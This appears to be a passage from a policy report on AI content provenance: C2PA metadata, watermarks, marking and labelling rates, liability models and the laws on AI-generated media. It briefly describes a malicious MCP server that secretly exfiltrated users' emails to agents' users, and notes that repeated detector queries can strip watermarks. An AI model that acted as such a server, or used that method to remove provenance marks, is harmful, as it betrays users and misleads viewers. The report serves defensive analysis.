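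Authorisation also can't prevent a server from misusing the access it receives. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. They suggest free tools to scan and certify servers, warnings in the official SDKs when an agent connects to an unverified server, and requirements by governments or large companies for their most critical servers. Similar measures accompanied the spread of HTTPS, but browsers could already check a website's certificate when those measures began. MCP's specification still lacks many of the security features that the suggested measures would promote, and its official registry has left source-code scanning for a later version.

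## Provenance marks on AI-generated media

A website can ask an agent for a credential before deciding whether to trust it, because the two are in contact at that point. But when someone sees an AI-generated picture on a social platform, the company whose model generated it is no longer involved. The viewer can learn where the picture came from only if that information stayed with the file or can be looked up. This requires several companies to handle the file correctly, and independent tests have found that they often don't.

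### One picture's route to the screen

Suppose someone uses a phone app to generate a realistic picture of a flooded town and posts it on a social platform. The app gets the picture from an image model that another company hosts.

The company whose model generates a picture can attach a mark as it does so. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and the public sees the marks as Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit as a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The company's software binds the manifest to the picture cryptographically and signs it. A certificate links the signature to the company, much as a website's certificate links a key to the site's name. If the company doesn't attach a manifest, people who receive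 the picture later have no credential to read.

The app handles the file next. If it resizes the picture or saves it in another format with software that doesn't support the standard, the manifest can disappear before the user sees the result. Most platforms also strip the manifest when they process uploaded files. A platform can preserve the information by reading and recording the manifest before it processes the file.

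Finally, the platform has to show viewers the provenance data it reads. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. AI Forensics' *AI Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports that some AI labels were hard to notice, and that people using Instagram on a desktop computer didn't see them.

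Let g be the share of AI-generated pictures that reach the platform with a readable mark, and r the share of those that the platform labels visibly. The share of AI-generated pictures with a visible label is g × r. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.3, viewers see a label on 12% of them. Marking is a two-sided measure because the gain from raising either share depends on the other. Raising r by ten percentage points adds 4 points to the labeled share when g is 0.4, but 9 points when g is 0.9.

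Even when a provenance label works as intended, it has limits. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that valid provenance data doesn't prove that content is true, and that its value depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. For example, a genuine photograph of an old flood keeps its valid credential when someone posts it as today's news. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specifications, adds that the tampering check skips part of the file, called the exclusion range. It also argues that some of the standard's advocates overstate what it can do, which could lead policymakers to trust it too much.

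### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

A manifest is metadata stored in the file alongside the picture rather than in the picture itself. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so it omits the manifest. Two other methods can survive a screenshot.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as slight changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-known example. A fingerprint is a number that software calculates from a picture's pixels, without changing them, and stores in a database beside the picture's credential. To identify an unknown picture, the software repeats the calculation and looks for a match.

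| Method | Where the information sits | How it fails | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file, beside the picture | Screenshots, format changes and most uploads remove it | Public software and a list of trusted signers |
| Watermark | In the pixels or the sound | It holds little data, and an attacker may remove or imitate it | A detector for that particular watermark |
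| Fingerprint | In a database | Matching is approximate, so it can miss a picture or match the wrong one | Access to the database |

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends combining all three methods, under the name Durable Content Credentials. A screenshot of the flood picture loses the manifest, but the watermark can still link it to a stored copy of the picture's credential. A viewer could then learn which tool made the picture and when, which is more information than most watermarks can hold.

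Suppose, for illustration, that metadata survives 20% of uploads and a watermark survives 90%. If the two fail independently, at least one survives in 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 92% of cases. Independence is a reasonable assumption only for ordinary handling, because someone who removes the metadata on purpose will probably attack the watermark too.

Watermarks also make platforms depend on AI companies. Anyone can check a C2PA signature with public software, but a platform can't find a watermark unless the company behind it provides a detector. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), OpenAI had a detector for the invisible marks in videos from Sora, its video generator, but kept it for internal use. Companies have some reason to restrict access, because an attacker with unlimited use of a detector could keep altering a picture until the detector no longer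 found the mark. OpenAI has since opened a detector to the public, but its documentation, *Content provenance*, strictly limits the number of checks and forbids repeated queries meant to evade a watermark.

### How many generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made the most detailed count in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They selected 50 image generators from web search results, Apple's App Store and the popular listings on Hugging Face. They created at least two pictures with each and searched the files for metadata, watermarks and C2PA data. They also read the documentation and any public code.

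They found some machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. This figure is generous, because five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. The other 14, or 28% of the sample, had no such gaps. Twelve systems used metadata, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard, and eight used an invisible watermark. (Google's Gemini used both methods, so it appears in both counts.)

Marking rates differed greatly between kinds of company. Of the ten systems whose developers ran their own models in their own products, eight marked their pictures. Of the other 40, most of which relied on somebody else's model, only 11 did. On Hugging Face, the researchers found marks in two of ten systems, although the developers of the underlying models often marked pictures in their own products.

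The marks didn't carry over from the developers' products to other companies' apps because developers had usually added them after generation, as a feature of their own product. A company that built on the model had to add its own. The Washington Post noticed the same gap in Sora, whose version for software developers added neither the visible logo nor Content Credentials. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend building robust watermarks into the models, so that an app's output would be marked unless its developer removed the watermark.

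Incentives probably matter as much as engineering. Many customers want pictures with no sign that AI made them. Nine of the 50 systems visibly marked their pictures, but users could avoid the mark in five of those systems, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Large companies may want marks themselves, to keep AI-generated pictures out of the data they use to train future models. Several also own platforms that such pictures could flood. These incentives fit the eight-in-ten marking rate among companies with their own models, although the study didn't test their motives.

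The 38% is a share of systems, so ChatGPT has the same weight as an obscure phone app. If people make most of their pictures with the largest generators, the share of marked pictures could be far higher. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that had no public detector. The results date from 2025, before several large providers extended their marking.

A developer's announcement isn't a reliable substitute for such tests. OpenAI stated that all Sora videos carried C2PA metadata. The Washington Post found the metadata in the clip it generated, but *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on an online forum, reported none in downloaded videos that had the visible logo. The two may have used different kinds of account or download, which would be a reason to test several account types and download methods for the same product.

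### How many marked files platforms label

In October 2025, The Washington Post confirmed that a clip made with Sora contained Content Credentials, then posted it on eight major social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a notice for viewers, who had to click into the video's description to see it. The notice described the clip as altered or synthetic but didn't mention AI.

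Testing a single clip can show that a system fails, but not how often. Indicator published a much larger test in the same month. Over three weeks, it put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, but the two tests used different files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The results also depended on the device Indicator used to upload a file.

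Much of the remaining failure came from generators and platforms using different formats for the same information. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news media standards body IPTC, describes these differences. IPTC maintains an older photo metadata format with a field that can identify a picture as AI-generated. Meta's generator filled in that field but attached no C2PA manifest. OpenAI and Google attached manifests, but in different versions of the C2PA standard.

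LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the older metadata field, so it recognised all files from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds of metadata but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests, so it recognised only files from OpenAI and Meta. Each platform therefore recognised files from two of the three generators, which would give a rate of 67% if the files were evenly divided among the generators. Instagram apparently read the older field but not C2PA.

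This is splintering, as with the incompatible fax machines, but it should be much easier to fix. IPTC recommends that every generator write the information in both forms. If Meta's generator had written both, in a version LinkedIn could read, LinkedIn could have labelled all three companies' files without changing anything. Pinterest could probably have labelled them all too if Google had filled in the older field, which Pinterest already read.

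### Companies that own both ends

Incompatible formats and mutual waiting can't explain all the missing labels. In its October test, Indicator found that Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Each company controls both the tools and the platforms, so it has no outside partner to wait for. Organisations that installed SSH on all their own computers were in the same position, but SSH spread quickly.

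The difference is probably in who benefits. An organisation that adopted SSH protected its own passwords. Labelling an AI-generated video mostly benefits viewers who might otherwise have believed it and people it could harm. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage in which labels were effective at informing people that content was fake. But a platform earns little from better-informed viewers. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at UC Berkeley, told Indicator that the results suggested disclosure wasn't the platforms' highest priority.

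Large companies also have internal coordination problems. The team that runs Instagram's uploads may have little contact with the team that builds Meta's image generator. But managers who considered labels urgent could get those teams to work together far more easily than two rival companies could coordinate. Platforms therefore seem to face the external-benefit problem as well as the coordination problem. In October, TikTok labelled videos made with its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, so it could evidently display labels but had not extended them to videos marked by outside tools.

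### A checking tool with almost nothing to check

The waiting is easier to see with photographs from cameras. In May 2025, the software company Digimarc released a Chrome extension that displays Content Credentials on web pages. PetaPixel tested it for two weeks and, in *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, judged it mostly useless because hardly any photos online had credentials to display.

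PetaPixel, a photography news site, had asked every camera manufacturer why it was reluctant to support the system. Many were in what the site calls a "wait and see" mode, waiting for news publications to adopt the system while the publications waited for more cameras to support it. This is unusually direct evidence of a stall, but it comes from one journalist's summary of private conversations, and a manufacturer might rather blame its partners than admit that it sees little demand.

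Figures from the standard's backers give a very different impression. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications" of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* also gives a figure of more than 6,000, but for members of its community. Adobe started the initiative to promote the standard, and its members include individual artists and photographers as well as companies. If both figures count the same members, C2PA's announcement treated membership as evidence of use.

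C2PA's own list of tested products is much shorter. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme, which checks that a product implements the standard correctly and securely. Over 120 other companies had expressed interest. This count understates use, because a company can implement the standard without taking the test, and the programme had a queue. The number of organisations with working products is therefore probably between 31 and 6,000.

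Even an accurate membership count is a poor measure of use, because an organisation can join to influence the standard, learn about it or show regulators that it is doing something. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all on C2PA's steering committee when The Washington Post ran its test, but the platforms owned by three of them removed the credentials from the clip. In March 2026, Meta was still on the committee, but its generator attached no Content Credentials.

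Product counts are also a weak measure because a camera that can sign photos adds nothing if its owner leaves the feature off or editing software removes the signature. More useful measures would be the share of newly uploaded pictures that arrive with a valid manifest, and the share of those that are shown to viewers with a label. Each large platform could calculate both from its own uploads.

### What the backers have changed

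Since 2025, the standard's backers have worked on several of these weak points. The conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, addresses incompatible versions. OpenAI passed it as a generator, which should make its manifests easier for other companies' software to recognise.

Large providers have also begun to share a watermark, Google's SynthID. In May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would carry SynthID as well as C2PA metadata. Because the API is included, apps built on OpenAI's models now receive marked images without any work by their developers. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July. Richardson and Kohli (2026), in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, report that the speech company ElevenLabs and the Korean internet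 company Kakao are adopting SynthID, and that Google has worked with NVIDIA to mark AI-generated video.

Google says SynthID had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. People had used the SynthID check in the Gemini app 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items. The ratio is only a rough guide, because many marked pictures never leave the user's device and some checks will have been of unmarked pictures. But it suggests that few people will upload a picture to a special tool before believing it.

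Google is therefore moving the check closer to where people see pictures. It added SynthID detection to Search in May and planned to add it to Chrome within weeks, then add C2PA credential checks to both. This is more convenient than a separate website but less effective than an automatic label, because users still have to ask whether a picture is AI-generated. The answer can also be hard to interpret. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, and a detected watermark is much stronger evidence than a model's opinion of how a picture looks.

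Phones have started to supply the signed photographs that Digimarc's extension lacked. Google's Pixel 10 attaches Content Credentials to pictures from its built-in camera app, and Google announced in May that video on three generations of Pixel phones would follow. Samsung's Galaxy S25 attached credentials only to pictures that its owner had edited with AI. Google also announced that Instagram would start to label photos and videos that carry camera credentials, so someone who posts an unedited Pixel photo there should see the benefit immediately.

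In deployment guidance published in July 2026, C2PA advises organisations buying software to ask vendors to demonstrate that credentials survive the organisation's actual workflow and that the software attaches them automatically, without staff having to turn on a setting. A government agency or publisher that follows this advice makes support for the standard a condition of sale, which gives vendors a reason to add it even if few viewers ask for it.

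Indicator's latest platform test came before most of these changes, so it is too early to say how much they have increased the number of labels. But Google was attaching C2PA metadata more consistently by March, and Gutelle (2026) reports that TikTok joined the steering committee in July, though the committee's history is a reason not to expect too much from a new member.

After new laws in California and the EU began to require generators to offer public detection tools, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 providers. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that they found no dedicated public detector for seven. Only one of the six detectors they found recognised all the test images from its own company's generator. A platform that relied on the other five would miss some marked images even if it checked every upload.

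### Generators that will never mark

The most common objection is that people who want to deceive will use a generator that adds no marks. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures do nothing about images from other tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue more broadly that many image models are free to download, and that as models get smaller, more people will be able to run them at home, where no company can require a mark.

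Some field evidence supports the objection. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it identified, half the rate in Indicator's first test. But the samples differ in other ways besides the posters' intentions, and nobody knows how many of these posts carried a mark when they were uploaded. The low rate could come from generators that don't mark their output, people who removed marks or platforms that ignored them.

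The objection applies to determined deceivers, but people can also be misled by accident. Someone may generate the flood picture as an illustration, and strangers may share it as news a day later. A mark from a commercial generator can correct that mistake because nobody tried to remove it. Marks may also hinder deceivers who have to avoid the best commercial tools, though this effect shrinks as free models improve.

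Marks can also identify honest sources, which was the original purpose of Content Credentials. PetaPixel argues that it is far easier to prove that a photo is real and unedited than to prove that one is fake, and criticises the Content Authenticity Initiative for shifting its attention to AI labels. The argument is strong because a deceiver gains by removing an AI label but gains nothing by removing a newspaper's signature from a genuine photo. To imitate the newspaper, the deceiver would have to steal its secret key or trick its staff into signing a false picture.

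Signing real photos doesn't rule out deception, because a person can point a signing camera at an AI-generated picture on a screen. The credential will correctly show that the camera took a photograph. Signing could also disadvantage honest people, because if viewers learn to expect a credential, they may doubt real footage from a witness whose older phone can't add one.

### When a missing mark means something

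*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent". That fairly describes current use, but whether a missing manifest is informative depends on how many AI-generated pictures, and how many other pictures, should have one.

Consider AI labels first. Suppose 20% of the realistic pictures that someone sees are AI-generated, and that a label reaches the viewer on a share d of those. Real photos never have the label. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated is

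0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8).

If d is 0.3, the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated is about 15%, so viewers learn very little from a missing label. If d rises to 0.9, the chance falls to about 2%, and viewers can reasonably assume that an unlabelled picture is real. But that trust would help anyone with an unmarked generator, so a missing label is reassuring only for pictures that were not made to deceive.

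Credentials on real photos work the other way round. Let c be the share of real photos that reach the viewer with a valid camera credential, and assume that no AI-generated picture has one. The chance that a picture without a credential is AI-generated is now

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − c)).

At c = 0.05 this is 21%, barely above the viewer's initial 20%. It passes 50% only when c exceeds 0.75, and reaches 96% when c is 0.99. Like the receiver of unsigned email, a viewer can't sensibly reject pictures without credentials until nearly all the honest ones have them. Photos taken before signing cameras existed will never have credentials, so a general rule for rejecting pictures without them could apply only to new pictures.

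C2PA advises people to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials. An invalid credential can mean that someone altered the file, so caution makes sense. But almost all photos on the web lack credentials today, so a missing one is a poor reason for caution.

A missing signature can be informative much sooner for a particular source, as with email from someone known to sign every message. If a news agency has signed every photo since a known date and offers the originals on its website, readers have reason to doubt a recent picture that is attributed to the agency but has no signed copy there.

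The same reasoning applies when someone claims that an embarrassing recording is fake. Suppose a politician says that someone made it last week with OpenAI's audio tools. If the original file is available and OpenAI's detector finds no watermark, that counts against the claim. A negative result is weaker evidence if the only copy has been through a social platform. OpenAI says the detector may also find nothing because an older model produced the file, editing damaged the watermark, or another company's tool made the file.

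## Legal duties on providers, deployers or both

AI companies can mark the pictures their systems generate and social platforms can show those marks, but neither can make the other do its part. A legislature can order both to act, and the EU, California and China have all passed rules on AI-generated media. The rules differ in whom they bind and when, which matters because a rule for one firm also changes what its partners do, sometimes for the worse.

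### A safety floor in a market with two firms

Laufer and colleagues trace these reactions in a formal model of a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist who adapts that AI model for one field. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of a company that uses a model such as GPT or Claude to build software that summarises doctors' clinical notes. The developer decides on training and general safeguards, while the software company decides how to test the summaries, when a person reviews them and how to monitor errors.

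In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The two firms agree on how to split the revenue. The developer will get a share δ and the specialist the rest.
3. The developer raises safety from 0 to β₀, at a cost of β₀².
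4. The specialist raises it from β₀ to β₁, at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)², and sells the product. The revenue equals β₁, since customers pay more for a safer product.

The developer earns δβ₁ − β₀², and the specialist earns (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until the next unit would cost more than its half of the revenue from that unit, which happens at 0.25. The developer does the same and also adds 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

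Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the two firms already reach together. The specialist must meet this requirement whatever the developer does. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist pays 0.49² = 0.2401 to comply and receives 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer also receives 0.245 but has no costs, so it earns more than its previous profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

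With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop investing, and safety drops to the floor. Within this range, a lower floor does more damage, and a floor of 0.38 would remove almost a quarter of the product's safety. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by withdrawing, so it keeps investing as before.

Letting the firms renegotiate doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's worked solution, the firms learn of the 0.49 floor and then choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, the specialist only breaks even, and safety is still 0.49.

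### Why a rule on both firms can benefit both

Suppose the regulator instead requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product. Each firm contributes 0.5, the revenue doubles to 1, and each earns 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25. The product is twice as safe and both firms are better off.

The two firms could not have reached this outcome just by promising each other to invest more. If the developer kept its promise and contributed 0.5, the specialist would do best by contributing only 0.25. The specialist would then earn 0.3125, instead of the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its promise. The developer would earn 0.125, less than with no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it contributes only 0.25, as it would without the promise. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device, because a penalty for breaking the agreement lets each firm rely on the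 other.

The table compares the outcomes under an equal split. The two middle rows apply the paper's formulas to floors on the specialist alone.

| Minimum safety | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
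| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone also reaches a safety of 1, but the developer contributes only just enough to keep the specialist in business. If the developer misjudged the specialist's costs even slightly, the specialist would leave the market and there would be no product. In this example, adding a floor for the developer divides the work more cheaply and leaves the specialist a profit, but doesn't make the product safer.

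### What the result depends on

Laufer writes that the model is "not a measure of any existing law". It assumes that the firms know each other's costs, that those costs rise with the square of effort, and that a regulator can measure safety and penalise every shortfall. The proofs cover only one developer and one specialist. If developers competed, one that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival, which would make free-riding less attractive. Laufer and colleagues leave that case to future research.

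In a revised version of the paper, both firms can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires in this version whenever both firms would have invested in both without regulation. If customers pay nothing for safety, the firms would not invest in it without regulation, so a weak rule has no safety investment to reduce. This case may be more relevant to harms to outsiders, such as people deceived by a forged picture.

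Regulating both firms can also reduce safety. In the simple example, if the minimum safety levels were 0.05 for the developer and 0.45 for the finished product, the developer would contribute only 0.05 and safety would fall to 0.45. In this model, a rule for the developer alone never reduces safety. The proof that both firms can gain does not cover cases in which safety and performance make each other much cheaper, because the market may already reward enough joint investment.

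The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) instead suggests that policymakers identify the harm precisely and then the actor best positioned to prevent it. Laufer objects that looking for a single best-placed actor misses how a rule for one firm changes what others do. Choosing one actor works well for a measure that one party can carry out alone, such as training a model to refuse requests. When a measure requires both a provider and a deployer to act, policymakers can still apply the principle to each party's part separately.

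### When one firm cannot replace the other's work

A two-sided measure differs from this model because neither firm can make up for what the other leaves out. A law that makes one side adopt the measure therefore gives the other side more reason to adopt it, whereas in the model a one-sided rule lets the other side do less.

In the earlier numerical example, if a law makes every provider adopt, deployers will adopt voluntarily because they gain 5 at a cost of 3. In the variant where most of the benefit goes to the public, a deployer gains only 2 at the same cost, so a law that binds only providers would fail. A law that binds only deployers would work in that variant, because providers would still gain 10 at a cost of 4.

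The law therefore has to bind each side that would lose by adopting a measure even if the other side had already adopted it. For provenance marks, that may well be both sides, because many of the generators' customers don't want the marks and platforms earn little from showing them.

The duties on providers and deployers also need compatible start dates. Deployers would have no models to use if they had to reject unsigned ones before providers had begun signing.

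### Three laws on AI-generated media

These are the starting dates for each group, as the rules stand in October 2026.

| Rules | Generators | Those who publish the content | Platforms | Makers of recording devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, for deployers | No duty merely for showing posts | No duty |
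| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | 2 August 2026 | No general duty | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2025 | No duty |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. Deployers have to inform people directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest need a clear label. The 2026 amendments to the Act set a later date, in December, for older generators.

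The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties began. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). It contains practical steps for both providers and deployers. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance. A company that ignores the code still has to meet Article 50 and would need another way to show that it does.

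A deployer can meet its duty to label under Article 50 even if the provider hasn't met its duty to mark. A company that publishes an AI-generated picture of a flood, for example, knows where the picture came from, so it doesn't need a mark to label it. The mark matters most when the picture reaches someone who doesn't know its origin, such as a social platform. But Article 50 doesn't require platforms to read marks on their users' posts, and someone who posts a picture for purely personal reasons is not a deployer under the Act.

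The EU therefore requires providers of AI generators to mark their output but does not require platforms to display those marks. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists labelling deepfakes as one possible measure. This gives regulators some influence over those platforms, though much less than a fixed duty would.

National authorities do most of the checking under Article 50, and violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Authorities can test a generator by making a picture and checking the file for a mark. An unlabelled deepfake is harder to catch, because the authority first has to find out that it is artificial. The provider's mark would help if it survived, so the provider's compliance also makes the deployer's duty easier to enforce.

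California's rules cover more of the steps between the generator and the viewer. Under SB 942, companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. AB 853 delayed these duties from January to August 2026 and added duties for other parties. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data in widely adopted formats and show users what they find, and they may not knowingly remove the data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let owners attach provenance data to what they record.

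For five months, generators must add marks that platforms can still legally delete. This order still makes sense, because platforms can test their software on real marked files before their own duty begins, and generators know the date from which large platforms must display the marks. When firms are waiting for each other to act, a law can provide the assurance that they cannot give each other. After January, a platform that follows the rules will still have no mark to display if a picture's generator failed to add one, but the company that broke the rules faces the penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. The state's attorney general and city and county lawyers can sue.

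SB 942 also uses contracts to reach companies that build on someone else's generator. These companies seldom marked their pictures when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them. A provider that licenses its generator must require the customer to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled it. AB 853 extends the rules to model repositories, which from January 2027 may not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the required disclosures. Neither rule can remove copies that people have already downloaded.

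China's AI-labeling duties for generation services, users and platforms all took effect on the same day. Services that generate content must put visible labels on content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the service. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check the metadata and label the content as AI-generated if the hidden label is there, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find neither but detect other traces of AI.

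Platforms in China therefore have a duty to act even when a generator has broken the rules. But a detector will sometimes attach a "suspected" notice to a real photograph. The rules also let a generator supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The generator must then keep a record for at least six months. Several agencies enforce the rules, including the Cyberspace Administration of China. Finding out how often platforms add the right notice would take a test like the one Indicator ran on Western platforms.

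### Documents for downstream developers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The documents must include details such as the tasks the model suits, the formats it accepts and the technical means of integrating it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

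A provider's documentation protects end users only if the deployer acts on it. Suppose a model often misreads drug doses in handwritten notes, and its provider reports this in the documentation. The company that makes the clinical-notes software can add a check for doses, but only if someone there reads the report. Without the report, the company would have to discover the problem through its own tests.

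These two halves take effect at very different times. The duty to document new models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The strictest duties for companies that build AI systems, such as testing and risk management, apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk. The 2026 amendments postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Many companies will therefore receive the documents well before they have their strongest legal reason to use them.

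A provider can comply with Article 53 by describing a weakness accurately and leaving it unrepaired, so the article also isn't a safety floor of the kind in Laufer and colleagues' model. The provider's documents still save the specialist time looking for problems, but for most models the article doesn't specify how safe the provider's own contribution must be.

### Caller ID with duties at both ends

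In the United States, phone companies at both ends of a call have legal duties to help detect faked numbers. Fraudsters often make a call appear to come from someone else's number. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large carriers to use the system from mid-2021 and gave many smaller ones more time.

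The signature includes one of three levels of assurance. At level A, the carrier vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At level B, it vouches only that it knows the customer. At level C, it vouches only for where the call entered its network.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reported that 54.8% of calls that month still had a signature when they arrived, the highest share the company had seen. The share was 44.5% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). Only 33.8% of calls in August arrived with level A. TransNexus sells software for signing calls and blocking unwanted ones, and its figures come from hundreds of its own customers, so they may not represent the whole country. A change in the mix of customers could also account for some of the rise since February.

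TransNexus attributes the missing signatures to older equipment. The signature travels with the data that sets up an internet-based call, and older telephone networks have no place for it. If a call crosses even one old section, the signature is lost, even when the first carrier signed the call and the last was ready to check the signature. If a call passes through three sections, each with an 80% chance of being internet-based, the signature survives only about 51% of the time (0.8³), even if the carriers at both ends obey the law.

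Large carriers have mostly replaced the old equipment. TNS (2026), another company that sells protection against unwanted calls, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. It blames the gap on smaller carriers' slower move to internet-based networks.

In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some carriers that sign calls deliberately route them through old equipment to remove evidence of who signed them. If so, this is a downgrade attack like those against email encryption, except that the caller's own carrier performs it.

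A signature that arrives isn't always reliable. The levels carry some information, since TransNexus classified 1.6% of level A calls as robocalls, its term for unwanted automated calls, and 7.8% of level C calls. But the ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. TNS also cites fraud with SIM boxes, machines that hold many ordinary mobile SIM cards, as a reason to trust level A less. A call from such a machine can look like a call from a normal customer.

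The FCC has had to keep adding duties. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), since 2022 the rules have also covered carriers that bring calls into the country and those that pass them along. In April 2026, the FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* proposed stricter standards for the three levels, closer checks on the companies a carrier accepts calls from, and an end to several loopholes.

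So legal duties at both ends of a call were not enough to protect most calls, although they probably achieved far more than voluntary adoption would have. Even when signatures do not lead to a call being blocked, they help investigators trace calls and give carriers' filtering software more information (FCC, 2026).

The closest parallel in AI is a picture that a generator marks, an editing app alters, and a platform then checks for marks. If the app deletes the metadata, the generator's provider and the platform can both comply and the viewer still sees no label. A watermark that survives editing reduces this risk, and so does a ban on removing marks if it covers intermediaries such as the app's provider.

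### Immature standards and small firms

One objection to mandates is that they may force companies to adopt a standard before anyone knows whether it works well. The FCC's STIR/SHAKEN mandate gives this objection some support, because it required a method that couldn't work across much of the existing phone network. Provenance marks are changing quickly, and a 2024 law requiring only C2PA metadata would have protected few pictures on social platforms, which routinely removed it.

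Legislators can instead specify the result and leave the method open. Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, and a voluntary code of practice provides the details. The Commission can revise the code much more easily than legislators can amend the Act. California's law similarly refers to widely adopted specifications without naming one.

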